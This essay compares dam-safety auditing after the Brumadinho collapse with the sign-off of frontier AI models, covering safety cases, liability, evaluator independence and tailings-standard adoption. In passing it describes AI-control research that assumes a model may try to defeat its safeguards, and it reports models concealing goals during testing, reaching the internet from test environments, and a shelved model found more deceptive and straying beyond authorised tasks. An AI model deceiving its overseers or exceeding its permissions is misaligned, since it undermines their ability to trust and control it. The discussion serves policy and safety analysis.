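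Its greatest limitation is its age. The results appeared about six months after the trial ended, and developers have released several generations of models since. A reviewer could not use it to sign off on a model released in December 2026 without separate evidence that the new model was no more helpful than the old ones.

### From something measured to something useful

Reviewers can expose gaps like this with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield and Rushby, among the first to propose structured safety cases, separate the "measured" claim that the evidence directly supports from the "useful" claim that somebody wants to make. The case must then give a theory that connects the two.

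In the biology trial, the measured claim is that novices with mid-2025 models did not complete the core tasks significantly more often than novices without them. The useful claim might be that a new model gives a novice no significant help towards a biological weapon. To infer the second claim from the first, a developer would have to argue that the new model is no more helpful than the old ones, that the tasks represent the difficult parts of the work, and that a determined attacker would not do much better than a volunteer with a few weeks available. A critic can raise a doubt about any of these steps, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a "defeater". Before anyone accepts the case, the developer must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

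With a safety case, TÜV SÜD could not have kept its warnings about Brumadinho separate from its verdict, because the case would have had to explain how the dam could be stable despite the gaps listed in the audit.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI assurance could address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to explain its claims to the public. They think random testing and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, provide "very low confidence" because nobody understands in detail how the models work and there is no theory for extending the results beyond the cases tested. They compare the common remedy, adjusting the model itself, to a fox guarding the henhouse.

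Aviation shows how much depends on choosing the right risks to guard against. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, when software has caused a modern airliner to crash, the fault has been in the safety requirements, never in the software's failure to meet them. In the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the designers had not properly dealt with the possibility that a single faulty sensor could make the software push the nose down. An AI model could likewise pass every test in its safety case and still cause a disaster that nobody had thought to include.

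A safety case can also make weak evidence look rigorous. The people who write one usually want to conclude that the system is safe, so Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards. They would accept an argument only if nobody could think of new information that would overturn it. No frontier developer could meet that standard today for a claim that its model is safe in general, but one might meet it for a narrower claim about what the model can reach.

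### Precautions that hold whatever the trigger

Bloomfield and Rushby consider the fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like an atomic bomb. Pointing out that the core does not contain enough of the right material is much more convincing than calculating that the necessary sequence of events is extremely unlikely, and it does not depend on anyone having listed every possible accident.

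Developers can sometimes do the same. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its website. If the agent does not have the payment system's password and cannot get it, it cannot use that password to move money, whether it would have done so because of a malicious instruction, a misunderstanding or a goal it concealed during testing. A filter for known kinds of malicious instruction protects against only the first of these causes. Similarly, Anthropic's models could not have reached the internet from their test environments if the test computers had lacked a network connection.

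Researchers at Redwood Research have developed this idea under the name "AI control". They design safeguards on the assumption that the model may be trying to defeat them, then have a team play the part of the model and attack the safeguards. Reviewers can also sign off on such safeguards more easily, because they can check whether an agent has access to the payment system but can't check in the same way whether it would ever want to steal. If a reviewer says the agent has no access, anyone who finds the password in its files can prove the reviewer wrong.

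Not every AI failure is brittle. Watching and correcting worked well enough for the overly flattering version of GPT-4o, because the harm built up gradually and OpenAI could reverse the change. OpenAI has long defended "iterative deployment", the gradual release of models so that society and the company can learn from their use, and it is right for problems of this kind. But the method offers little protection against the theft of a model's weights or the spread of instructions for a weapon. Nobody can take these back, so the precautions have to be in place before release.

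The comparison with dams has two weaknesses here. An engineer can test a sample of tailings in a laboratory for brittleness, but nobody has an equivalent test for a model, so the developer has to judge which failures might come without warning. Isolation also removes much of what makes a model useful. Customers want agents that can read their email and change their software, and a model that answers questions about biology reveals knowledge in its answers, which withholding passwords cannot prevent. In such cases the developer has to rely on filters, account checks and monitoring, whose strength is much harder to establish.

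### How much caution is enough

Taken literally, the advice to prepare for any trigger has no limit, because somebody can always imagine a worse failure. The only complete precaution is not to release the model, but people would then lose any medical advances or cheaper services it might have brought. A reviewer who can always ask for one more safeguard can delay a release indefinitely without having to consider those losses.

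Safety engineers have a partial answer in the rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* defines this as taking all reasonable measures until the cost and other effects of going further are "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The word "grossly" tilts the decision towards safety, since an operator cannot refuse a precaution just because it costs slightly more than it is worth.

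Suppose a supporting bank would halve the yearly chance of a failure that would kill 200 people, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. On average, it would save 0.01 lives a year. If the bank cost $1 million a year, that would be $100 million for each life saved, and an operator could reasonably call the cost grossly disproportionate. If it cost $50,000 a year, or $5 million for each life saved, the operator would find it hard to justify refusing.

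Nobody can do this calculation with much confidence for a frontier model. If estimates of the chance of a disaster differ by a factor of a thousand, so do estimates of the cost of each life saved. The rule is still useful for cheap precautions, such as removing passwords that an agent does not need, which are worthwhile on almost any estimate. It also rightly requires the developer to show that a safeguard costs far too much, rather than requiring the reviewer to prove that disaster would follow without it. But it cannot settle whether a developer should withhold a very useful model because of a small and disputed chance of catastrophe.

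ALARP also depends on an earlier decision that the risk is tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby call tolerability a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who gets the benefit. Britain worked out its approach after a public inquiry into nuclear safety. Hong Kong wrote numerical limits for landslide risk into its regulations, and Morgenstern describes how North Vancouver in Canada adopted the same limits after consulting residents extensively.

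In mining, the accountable executive confirms that the risk from a dangerous dam is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), although the executive's company would have to pay for any further precautions. Using the term does not by itself make a dam safe. Vale had an "ALARP zone" in its own risk management system, and after the disaster it had to argue to CGU that the federal police had misunderstood the zone. For frontier models, a public body should decide which risks are tolerable. The developer could then argue that it has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the remaining risks, and an outside reviewer could check that argument before signing.

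## Liability and the power to refuse

A reviewer can find a danger and report it honestly without changing anything. How much protection a signature gives depends partly on what the signer stands to lose if the statement is wrong, such as money, a licence or liberty. It also depends on whether the signer can refuse to sign without losing a career or a major client, and whether the signer can stop the operation until somebody deals with the objection.

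A signer can have the power to stop work, a great deal to lose, or the freedom to refuse without having the others. TÜV SÜD's engineers at Brumadinho had the first two, but they did not act as if they were free to refuse.

Under the *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management*, review board members risk their reputations, although the standard attaches no penalty to bad advice. They can write what they think, and the operator must not retaliate against employees or contractors who report concerns in good faith. But the executive who receives the board's advice also appoints its members. The standard requires the board's review but not its approval, so the operator can keep building even if the board disagrees.

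### Seventeen refusals

Dam auditors in Brazil have more power than this. If an owner files a negative stability declaration, or none, the dam may not take more tailings, and it enters the lowest of three emergency levels. That level requires closer inspection but not evacuation, which supports TÜV SÜD's claim that a refusal in 2018 would not have moved the people below the dam. The ban on new tailings would have had little effect on Vale at Brumadinho, because the dam had received none since July 2016. But TÜV SÜD's Makoto Namba expected a refusal to stop all work at the mine.

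The next regular declarations were due at the end of March 2019, nine weeks after the collapse. By then police had arrested two TÜV SÜD engineers, whom a court later released. This time, outside auditors refused to renew the declarations for 13 of Vale's dams and four of its dikes, according to Safe to Work's *Vale fails safety certification for 17 dams and dikes*. Vale said the auditors had re-evaluated the available data using new calculation methods and more conservative assumptions about strength.

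Nothing in that explanation suggests that the dams had weakened since their last declarations. The auditors had changed their assumptions, using the same discretion that had allowed TÜV SÜD to settle on 1.05.

Fear of liability may have made auditors admit what the data had already shown. Seven of the 17 structures were disused upstream dams, the type that failed at Brumadinho, and Vale had already evacuated the areas below them. The auditors were also fairly selective. Vale had more than 150 dams by one panel member's count, though not all needed a declaration. Auditors who cared only about protecting themselves could have refused many more.

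The auditors may instead have been mostly protecting themselves. An engineer who had just seen two others arrested had little to gain from signing for a doubtful dam. Refusing was also unusually easy that spring. Vale said the refusals would not affect its production forecast, so few of these auditors were in Namba's position of having to stop a working mine. Some may simply have been following or anticipating stricter rules, since the regulator banned upstream dams in February and, during 2019, set a minimum factor of safety of 1.3 for undrained conditions.

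The first explanation seems more convincing for the seven upstream dams. There is too little public evidence to judge the other ten structures, and their later survival would not show which explanation is right. If each of 17 dams had a 1-in-100 chance of failing in any given year, there would be a 30% chance that all of them were still standing after seven years.

Defensive refusals do harm even when they keep unsafe dams from being signed off, because they make refusals less informative. In the earlier invented example, 500 of 10,000 dams are unsafe. A strict signer refuses 450 of the unsafe dams and 475 of the safe ones, so a refused dam has about a 49% chance of being unsafe. If a frightened signer instead refused 490 of the unsafe dams and 3,800 of the safe ones, that chance would fall to about 11%. Regulators would have more than four times as many refusals to investigate, and people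 might leave their homes because a signer was afraid.

Brazilian homicide law was the same in June 2018 and March 2019, but by the later date auditors thought it more likely to be enforced against them. Their fear of prosecution will probably fade as people forget the arrests, so a system that depends on fear of a rare disaster may work best just after one.

### The price of a wrong signature

TÜV SÜD responded to the disaster by giving up dam safety assessments. Mining Weekly's *TÜV SÜD pulls out of dam safety checks after Brazil disaster*, from August 2019, quotes TÜV SÜD's chief executive, Axel Stepken, as saying that the operator was responsible for safety. That is true under most rules, but if it means that the auditor has no responsibility, outsiders have little reason to value the auditor's signature.

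TÜV SÜD estimated its legal and other costs at about €75 million, and a Brazilian court froze 60 million reais (about $15 million) of its assets. But Stepken said that the disaster had not reduced the company's other orders, and TÜV SÜD went on inspecting pipelines and power stations. This weakens the argument that reputation keeps auditors honest, although Arthur Andersen did collapse after Enron.

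A simple calculation shows why even large penalties may not deter a careless signer. Suppose *B* is the benefit of signing, including future work from the client, *p* is the chance that a disaster will follow, and *L* is what the signer would then lose. A signer who cares only about money will refuse when

p × L > B

If signing is worth €1 million and a disaster would cost the signer €75 million, the signer will refuse only if the chance of disaster is above about 1.3%. If a disaster would cost the signer €600 million, that threshold falls to about 0.17%. But a firm cannot lose more than it has, so an evaluator with €5 million in assets would have a financial reason to refuse only when the chance of disaster was above 20%, however large the damages a court might award.

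Many signers also care about the people who could die, and a prison sentence does not depend on a firm's assets. The calculation still suggests that the threat of a lawsuit against a small AI evaluator would do little to prevent a catastrophe, and that suing it afterward would not compensate the victims.

### Nearly eight years in court

About 1,500 survivors and relatives are claiming some €600 million from TÜV SÜD's German parent company in Munich. According to the news agency KNA's *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (2026), the court scheduled hearings for 2, 3 and 10 December after a six-month break. *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* (Nascimento, 2026) reports that engineers who certified the dam will testify. The case has lasted more than five years, and the technical reports the court commissioned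 had still not arrived in late November. The court is considering whether the parent company is responsible at all for events in Brazil.

Since 2019, Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager on suspicion of negligent homicide, but they have not brought charges. ECCHR, a human rights organisation that supports the complaint, warns in its December 2026 statement *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* that the time limit expires in January 2029. In May the prosecutors said they expected to finish by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany (re role in Brumadinho dam collapse)*. TÜV SÜD denies any legal responsibility for the collapse.

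The Brazilian criminal case has moved further, with hearings that began in February 2026 and will run until May 2027. The judge may then send the case to a jury (Costa, 2026, *Brumadinho tragedy case heads to court after seven years*). The hearings began with 15 defendants: 11 former directors, managers and engineers of Vale and four TÜV SÜD employees. In April the Superior Court of Justice overturned a 2024 ruling that had dismissed the case against Fabio Schvartsman, Vale's chief executive at the time of the disaster (Agência Brasil, 2026, *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy*). That brought the number of accused to 16 (Mining.com, *Brazil court reinstates charges against former Vale CEO*).

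In June the same court rejected requests by engineers from Vale and TÜV SÜD to end the proceedings, Correio da Manhã (2026) reported. One of them, Felipe Figueiredo Rocha, had argued that a federal police report on the collapse revealed a circumstance, missing from the indictment, that might break the causal link between his conduct and the deaths. Federal prosecutors advised the court that it could not accept such arguments without examining the evidence in depth, according to MPF's *Informativo 5/2026* (2026). Rocha could therefore raise the argument again at trial.

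Causation would be even harder to prove against an evaluator who had signed off on an AI model. If a criminal used the model to help make a weapon, the victims would probably have to show that the criminal would have failed without the model, and that the developer would not have released it without the signature. The evaluator could find plenty of experts to dispute both claims.

Vale has paid far more than anyone else, mostly through a 2021 settlement with the state of Minas Gerais worth about 37.7 billion reais. By December 2025 it had carried out 81% of that agreement, so money has reached the affected region long before any court has decided who was to blame.

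Criminal cases over Fundão have been slower still. The first criminal conviction, of Samarco and three former managers, came in September 2026, almost 11 years after the dam failed, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Justiça condena Samarco e três ex-gerentes por tragédia em Mariana (MG)* (2026). Costa's *TRF-6 retoma julgamento de recursos do rompimento da barragem em Mariana* (2026) reports that an earlier ruling had acquitted all 11 defendants.

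### An owner who cannot point to the auditor

The English case against BHP over Fundão rests partly on Brazilian environmental law, which makes a "polluter" pay for damage regardless of fault. The High Court found that BHP counted as a polluter because, together with Vale, it controlled Samarco and was its "directing mind", according to Linklaters' *English High Court rules in claimants favour in Brazilian dam liability judgment*. The court also found BHP liable based on fault.

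In May 2026, the Court of Appeal refused BHP permission to appeal any of the liability findings. BHP could appeal only on the interest it owed on legal costs, for which the trial judge had given permission, according to Solicitors Journal's *Município de Mariana v BHP*. The next trial, on causation and damages for a selection of claimants, starts in April 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK Court of Appeal rejects BHP's appeal in legal case* (2026).

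The claim is worth £36 billion and involves more than 600,000 people, which has made it hard to manage. BHP has complained that a fight between two law firms for control of the case is disrupting trial preparations, according to Law360's *Pogust-BGI Dispute Threatens £36B Dam Trial Prep, BHP Says*. Parreiras (2026) reports in *Justiça britânica autoriza recurso sobre troca de advogados de atingidos* that the Court of Appeal will decide whether a committee of clients can replace the firm that represents 442,000 claimants.

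Under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, an AI developer could not escape liability by producing an evaluator's signature, so it would want the signature to be accurate rather than merely favourable. Strict liability could also stop a parent company from using a subsidiary it controls to avoid responsibility. But it would be hard to decide what the developer had caused. The source of the tailings in the Doce river is undisputed, whereas a criminal who uses a model makes their own choices. Strict liability for everything users do could make ordinary, useful models impossible to sell. It fits better where the model itself breaks into a computer system, or where thieves take weights that the developer failed to protect.

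### The engineer's boss and the engineer's bonus

Because courts act years after a disaster and managers can pressure engineers at any time, Hopkins concentrates in *Addressing the Organisational Weaknesses that Contribute to Disaster* on who engineers report to and what the company pays them for. Hopkins, a sociologist, served on the expert panel behind the tailings standard, but his proposals go further than the standard.

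Hopkins points out that the site engineer often has to manage people and budgets too, and so has to settle the conflict between safety and production alone and in private. He would have the engineer report mainly through a line of safety managers that ends with the accountable executive, and only secondarily to the mine manager. A supervisor in the safety line would set the engineer's goals and conduct the annual appraisal. The mine manager could still argue for a cheaper or faster option, but would have to do so openly with someone of similar rank.

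The accountable executive would have no production targets. The company's board would appoint or confirm this executive, who could go to the board without waiting for the next quarterly meeting. If the accountable executive disagreed with the head of operations, the chief executive would hear both sides and decide.

Pay matters for the same reason. An independent report after Brumadinho found that Vale had linked the bonuses of its dam safety staff almost entirely to financial targets. Vale later gave safety more weight. The tailings standard asks operators to base such bonuses at least partly on public safety and the dam's integrity. Hopkins would pay a fixed salary to people whose main job is controlling risk, raised if necessary to make up for the lost bonus. He also warns against rewarding production staff for low injury rates, because this mainly teaches them not to report injuries.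 He prefers prizes for the most useful reports of problems.

BP is his main example. After its 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, the company gave its engineers a separate reporting line and placed staff from a central safety department in its local businesses. This shows that a large company can organize itself this way. Disasters are too rare in any one company to test whether doing so prevents them, and safety staff who sit apart from production may hear about problems later. But one clear advantage of the proposal over legal liability is that it affects the engineer's interests before anyone signs.

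AI developers would find parts of it difficult. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is also its chief science officer, the kind of combination Hopkins would forbid. Safety staff at the large developers often receive much of their pay in shares, so a successful release can make them richer. Developers can also use shares to keep people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened departing employees, in their exit agreements, with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists revealed them, and it said it had never enforced them. A developer that wanted its safety staff to feel free to refuse could pay them mostly in cash, and would probably have to pay them a lot.

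### Who can stop a release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

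This is evidence that a developer can refuse to release a model it has already paid to train. OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models in the meantime, so the delay was probably expensive. OpenAI also behaved better than Vale did in 2018, because it did not lower the standard to fit an unwelcome result from its engineers.

But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed it by weeks rather than years. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have kept to its decision if the problem had taken two years to fix, as Namba expected at Brumadinho. The model's faults would also have annoyed customers, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to wait. A company's willingness to wait would be better tested by a model that was polite and reliable but also very good at designing pathogens.

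| Who judges | Something to lose | Freedom to refuse | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian dam auditor | Contracts, assets and possibly liberty | Weak, since the owner can hire another firm | Strong, since a dam without a positive declaration takes no more tailings |
| Review board under the tailings standard | Mostly reputation | Partial, since the operator appoints the board | None |
| METR | Reputation and future access to models | Fairly strong, since developers do not pay it | None |
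| OpenAI's leadership | Sales, staff and reputation | Limited by competition | Complete |

The people who can stop a release are therefore also the ones who gain most from it. OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem by giving a safety committee of its board the authority to delay releases. The White House accord gives outside auditors no such authority and sets no penalties. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine the company if it refuses. A recall works poorly, however, once people have downloaded the weights.

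### "Imminent" risk and the courts

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording imprecise and said it would change it. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

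The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy before deploying an advanced system. Developers that deployed one without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Under Anthropic's bill, by contrast, the government would have to go to court to delay a deployment.

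There are good reasons to involve a court. An administration with the power to block models could use it against a company it disliked, or to favour one it liked. Developers also need some protection from officials who can always find another concern. A judge would require evidence and give reasons, and the developer could respond.

On 24 January 2019, the day before the Brumadinho dam collapsed, nobody could have persuaded a judge that a collapse was imminent, because the dam's instruments had given no reliable warning. The engineers did know that the safety margin was too small, but that knowledge would have been almost useless under a legal test that required imminent danger. Dangerous models may give as little warning. By the time a government can prove that someone is about to use a model for an attack, the model will already have been available for weeks or months. A better test would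 be whether the model meets a safety criterion that a public body set before the evaluation began.

Congress could also combine the two approaches. If a qualified evaluator refused to sign, the release would pause automatically for perhaps 30 days. During that time the developer could fix the problem, ask a public body to assign a second evaluator, or persuade a judge to lift the pause. A refusal would therefore have consequences, but the evaluator could not permanently block a product alone. Thirty days is a long time when a competitor releases four models in seven weeks, so developers would strongly oppose this proposal. The risk of delay would also give them a strong and useful incentive to involve evaluators early.

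Leaving out licences has advantages too. Only a few hundred people do this work full time, and a slow licensing system could exclude some of the best. A government could also refuse licences to evaluators who criticised it. But losing a licence is one of the few penalties a careless signer can face before a disaster, and the bill contains no obvious substitute.

### What an evaluator should answer for

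Proposals about AI liability mostly concern developers. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even when a whole industry does less. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat owner had breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. Voluntary safety standards can therefore gain legal force as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done.

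By the same reasoning, an evaluator that ran only the customary tests might be negligent if a cheap extra test would have exposed the danger. This is fair in principle, but evaluation methods change every few months, so a jury looking back after a disaster will easily think of a test that somebody should have run.

Kierans and colleagues also suggest learning from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's liability for accidents. They would have a federal body certify AI developers' safety practices and use a liability cap to encourage developers to take part. Under a scheme like Price-Anderson, victims of a nuclear accident should be paid quickly, but Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that a liability cap doesn't limit the damage. Victims or taxpayers usually bear the losses above the cap.

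An early version of California's SB 813 would have tied liability even more closely to sign-off. A developer certified by an approved private body could have used the certificate as a defence against injury claims. That would make certificates very valuable, and developers would look hard for the body that granted them most easily. A certificate should count as evidence that the developer took care, but not as conclusive proof.

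Immunity makes more sense for testing and for honest refusals. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" under which developers would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing models in good faith. Evaluators under contract need similar protection, because a refusal that delays a release could cost the developer hundreds of millions of dollars, and even a weak lawsuit could ruin a small non-profit. The law could protect an evaluator who refuses honestly and gives reasons, even if the refusal later proves mistaken.

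However, protecting refusals while punishing wrong approvals would encourage evaluators to refuse whenever they were in doubt. Published reasons and an assigned second opinion would help, because they would soon make it visible if an evaluator kept refusing models without good grounds.

Insurance could let small evaluators accept some liability. Insurers might also do some of the supervising by charging less to evaluators with better methods. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are none for AI catastrophes. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Evaluators might therefore find cover only for small claims, unless governments agreed to take on the largest ones.

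### Between easy signatures and none

Evaluators have no financial reason to be careful if they face too little liability, but nobody may be willing to sign if they face too much. TÜV SÜD's exit from dam assessment is weaker evidence of the second risk than it seems, because the firm left after a disaster at a dam whose declaration it had signed. Other firms stayed in the business and signed for some dams while refusing others, as auditors are supposed to do.

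A better example comes from the American bond market. Until 2010, rating agencies were not legally liable as experts when companies quoted their ratings in official documents for selling bonds. The Dodd-Frank Act removed this protection that July, and the large agencies immediately refused to let companies quote their ratings. The rules required sellers of some loan-backed bonds to disclose the bonds' ratings, so that part of the market stalled. Within days the Securities and Exchange Commission suspended the requirement, and it later extended the suspension indefinitely. The agencies kept rating bonds throughout, and by refusing to have their ratings quoted, they avoided the new liability.

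The bond market has few large rating agencies with spare staff, and frontier AI has even fewer qualified evaluators, so by refusing to sign, the evaluators could prevail as quickly as the agencies did. If a law made sign-off compulsory and exposed every signer to unlimited damages, METR and its peers could decline. Legislators would then have to stop all releases or drop the liability, and they would probably drop the liability.

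The dilemma is less severe if the evaluator and the developer are liable for different things. The developer, which has the money and controls the model, should remain responsible for compensating victims whether or not anyone signed. The evaluator should be responsible for making a narrow statement honestly and carefully, such as which version it tested, how, and whether the results met the criterion. German law treats financial auditors in roughly this way. It caps the liability of a listed company's auditor at €16 million for simple negligence, but sets no cap for gross negligence or intent.

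Penalties can also be smaller if they are more likely. Suppose a second team repeats one evaluation in five and would notice any careless result. If signing carelessly gains an evaluator €1 million, a penalty of just over €5 million would remove the incentive. If only a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening could expose the carelessness, the penalty would have to exceed €1 billion. An evaluator could survive the smaller penalty or insure against it, and would face it within weeks, while the people who signed still worked there.

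This works only where someone else has already set the limit, which no one had done at Brumadinho, and where a second team can tell a careless result from an unlucky one. That seems feasible for tests of known abilities, such as finding flaws in software. But two careful teams may reasonably disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer, and a penalty would fall on the team that had been more candid about its doubts. Evaluators should be free to leave such claims out of what they sign, and a developer that wants to release the model anyway should have to do so in its own name.

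## Adoption of the tailings standard and its results so far

Mining companies have had more than six years to apply the tailings standard. They can show a good deal of conformance, meaning their dams have the engineers, documents and reviews the standard requires. Nobody has yet shown that dams fail less often as a result.

Conformance with the standard does not directly measure a dam's stability. A stable dam may fall short because its operator has not finished consulting the people downstream, and there may be undiscovered weak clay beneath a dam that conforms fully.

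### Two deadlines

In 2020 the members of ICMM, the association of large mining companies, promised that their dams classed as Extreme or Very High would conform to the standard by August 2023 and all their others by August 2025. After the second deadline, ICMM counted 836 dams, of which 67% conformed fully and 33% partly, according to CIM Magazine's *ICMM reports two thirds of tailings facilities now in full conformance*. The share that conformed fully was over 80% in the two highest classes and between 53% and 65% in the others.

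Up to a fifth of the most dangerous dams therefore still did not fully conform to the standard two years after their deadline. Emma Gagen, an ICMM director, replied that the standard is very demanding and that companies cannot work on every requirement at once. That is reasonable, and the companies were right to start with the dams that could do the most harm. But the standard has 77 requirements, so "partial conformance" could mean anything from one late document to a dam that needs rebuilding.

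The regional figures are also hard to interpret. Members' dams in North America had a full conformance rate of 58%, below the 62% in Africa, according to Creamer Media's *ICMM report shows full GISTM conformance lagging* (2025). North American operators may have more old dams with missing records, or they may assess themselves more strictly. ICMM's summary does not give the status of individual dams, so finding it requires going through each company's disclosures.

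### Who checks the figures

ICMM compiled its totals from those disclosures. Modern Mining (2026) described the conformance as "self-assessed" and still needing an independent audit. The totals do not show how many assessments an outsider has checked.

The Global Tailings Management Institute is supposed to provide the audits. ICMM, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the investors' network PRI founded it in January 2025. Independent assessors will audit dams and certify those that conform to the standard, according to AAP's *New independent institute to drive and assess the implementation*. Companies that sign up commit to the standard and the audits, and UNEP suggests that this might improve their access to insurance.

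Progress has been slow. In early 2026 the institute's first chief executive, Ed Toms, was still looking forward to helping appoint qualified auditors, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Global tailings institute advances toward certification rollout with leadership changes*. As of April, the institute was to provide independent assurance "soon", according to Creamer Media's *GISTM gaining traction* (2026). So fifteen months after its launch, it had no audit results to compare with the companies' own figure of 67%. AI developers have promised to hire their auditors much faster, but agreeing on how to audit is harder than hiring an auditor.

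Most of the world's dams are outside ICMM's count. Mining Indaba's *Safer, smarter, stronger* puts the number of mining and metals facilities at more than 15,000. If that is right, ICMM's members operate fewer than 6% of them, and the dams their operators assess as fully conforming make up less than 4%.

Coverage looks much better when measured by company value. Companies committed to the standard made up about 52% of the listed industry by market value, according to an investor count published by the Church of England, whose pension fund has pressed mining companies on dam safety. Another 126 smaller companies had not confirmed they would adopt it. Neither figure includes state-owned or private companies, where a pension fund has no shareholders to organise.

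### What companies told their investors

The best data on tailings dams before the standard come from a request that investors sent to 726 listed companies in April 2019, a few months after Brumadinho. *Tailings facility disclosures reveal stability risks* (Franks, Stringer and colleagues, 2021) compiles the answers. Only 107 companies disclosed anything, but they described 1,743 dams.

The investors asked whether an independent engineer had ever raised notable concerns about a dam's stability or failed to confirm that it was stable, "even if later certified as stable by the same or a different firm". The question is well designed because a company that has replaced a reluctant auditor still has to answer yes. Companies answered yes for 10% of their dams. The share was 18.3% for active upstream dams, about twice the share for active downstream dams and six times the share for dry stacks,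 where the operator removes much of the water before piling up the tailings. Age, height, volume, earthquake hazard and weather could not fully explain the high share for upstream dams.

ICMM members generally reported fewer problems than other companies, though for several types of dam they still reported problems at roughly 10–20% of them. Franks and colleagues take the difference as some support for the view that good management makes dams more stable. The support is weak because companies decided for themselves what to report, and one that rarely asked independent engineers to look would have had few concerns to disclose. Companies had never formally considered the downstream effects of a collapse for 29% of the dams, and they could not produce complete engineering records for 15%.

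Repeating the survey today would usefully describe current dams but would measure progress poorly. The question covers a dam's whole history, so once an engineer has raised a concern, an honest operator must always answer yes, even after fixing the problem. A follow-up survey would need questions about concerns raised since 2020 and about how many engineers had examined each dam.

### Failures per dam and failures per tonne

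Researchers disagree about the trend in tailings dam failures before the standard, partly because they use different denominators to calculate failure rates. Nahyan Rana and colleagues found 303 reported failures between 1965 and 2020, which killed 2,024 people. Their summary, the University of Waterloo's *Historical frequency and impact of dam failures*, describes the number of failures per year as roughly constant while the number of new dams per year rose about fourfold. The failure rate per dam therefore fell. But the average failure released more tailings as dams grew, and the damage downstream increased, especially after 2014.

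The watchdog World Mine Tailings Failures instead divided serious failures by mine production. *No reduction in tailings dam failures over the past two decades* reports that the watchdog found 0.09 failures per billion tonnes in both the 2000s and the 2010s, and 0.1 once it included the failures since 2019. *Rates and Causes of Tailings Dam Failures*, a review of two databases, found that failure rates had fallen since 2000 for all three main ways of raising a dam, except in Brazil.

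These results are compatible because they measure different things. The failure rate per dam helps an engineer choose a design, but the number of failures and the distance the mud travels are more useful to a family in a mining valley. None of the studies covers enough years after August 2020 to test the standard.

### The failures since 2020

The WISE Uranium Project keeps a public list of tailings accidents, which it describes as incomplete. The list includes some collapsed waste heaps and leaks as well as dam failures. A simple count gives four incidents for 2021, seven for 2022, two for 2023, six for 2024 and ten for 2025. A reader could conclude from the counts up to 2023 that the standard was working, or from those up to 2025 that it had made things worse.

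The table gives the more serious or better documented failures, with one from August 2026 that happened after the list's last update.

| Failure | Operator or owner | Reported harm | Had it adopted the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagersfontein, South Africa, September 2022 | Jagersfontein Developments | Two dead, one missing; more than 300 people displaced | Not known to have |
| Williamson, Tanzania, November 2022 | Petra Diamonds | 12.8 million cubic metres released; three injured | Not known to have |
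| Iduapriem, Ghana, February 2025 | AngloGold Ashanti | 80,000 cubic metres of water containing cyanide released | Yes, as an ICMM member |
| Chambishi, Zambia, February 2025 | Sino-Metals | 50,000 cubic metres of acidic slurry released; mass fish kill in the Kafue river | Not known to have |
| Llallagua, Bolivia, March 2025 | Corporación Minera de Bolivia | Two dead; 47 homes destroyed | Not known to have |
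| Morowali, Indonesia, March 2025 | PT Indonesia Morowali Industrial Park | Three workers buried | Not known to have |
| Morowali, Indonesia, February 2026 | QMB New Energy Materials | One machine operator buried | Not known to have |
| Santa Fe mine, Mexico, March 2026 | Industrial Minera Sinaloa | Tailings poured into the mine below; two dead | Not known to have |
| Dikwena, South Africa, August 2026 | One Chrome, on Samancor's land | One injured; a railway, power lines and a stream damaged | Not known to have |

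"Not known to have" is weaker than "no". A company can adopt the standard without joining ICMM, and accident reports rarely mention it.

The table is too small a sample to show whether the standard has made dams safer. Only one of the nine failures happened at a company known to have adopted it. But if ICMM's members run about 6% of the world's dams and those dams were no safer than the rest, we would expect about half a failure among the nine to be at a member's dam. Either zero or one would therefore be consistent with the standard having had no effect. The count also depends on how failure is defined. The Iduapriem dam released contaminated water rather than a wave of mud, and reportedly nobody died, so one analyst might count it as a failure of the standard while another might leave it out.

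### A dam that was not on the register

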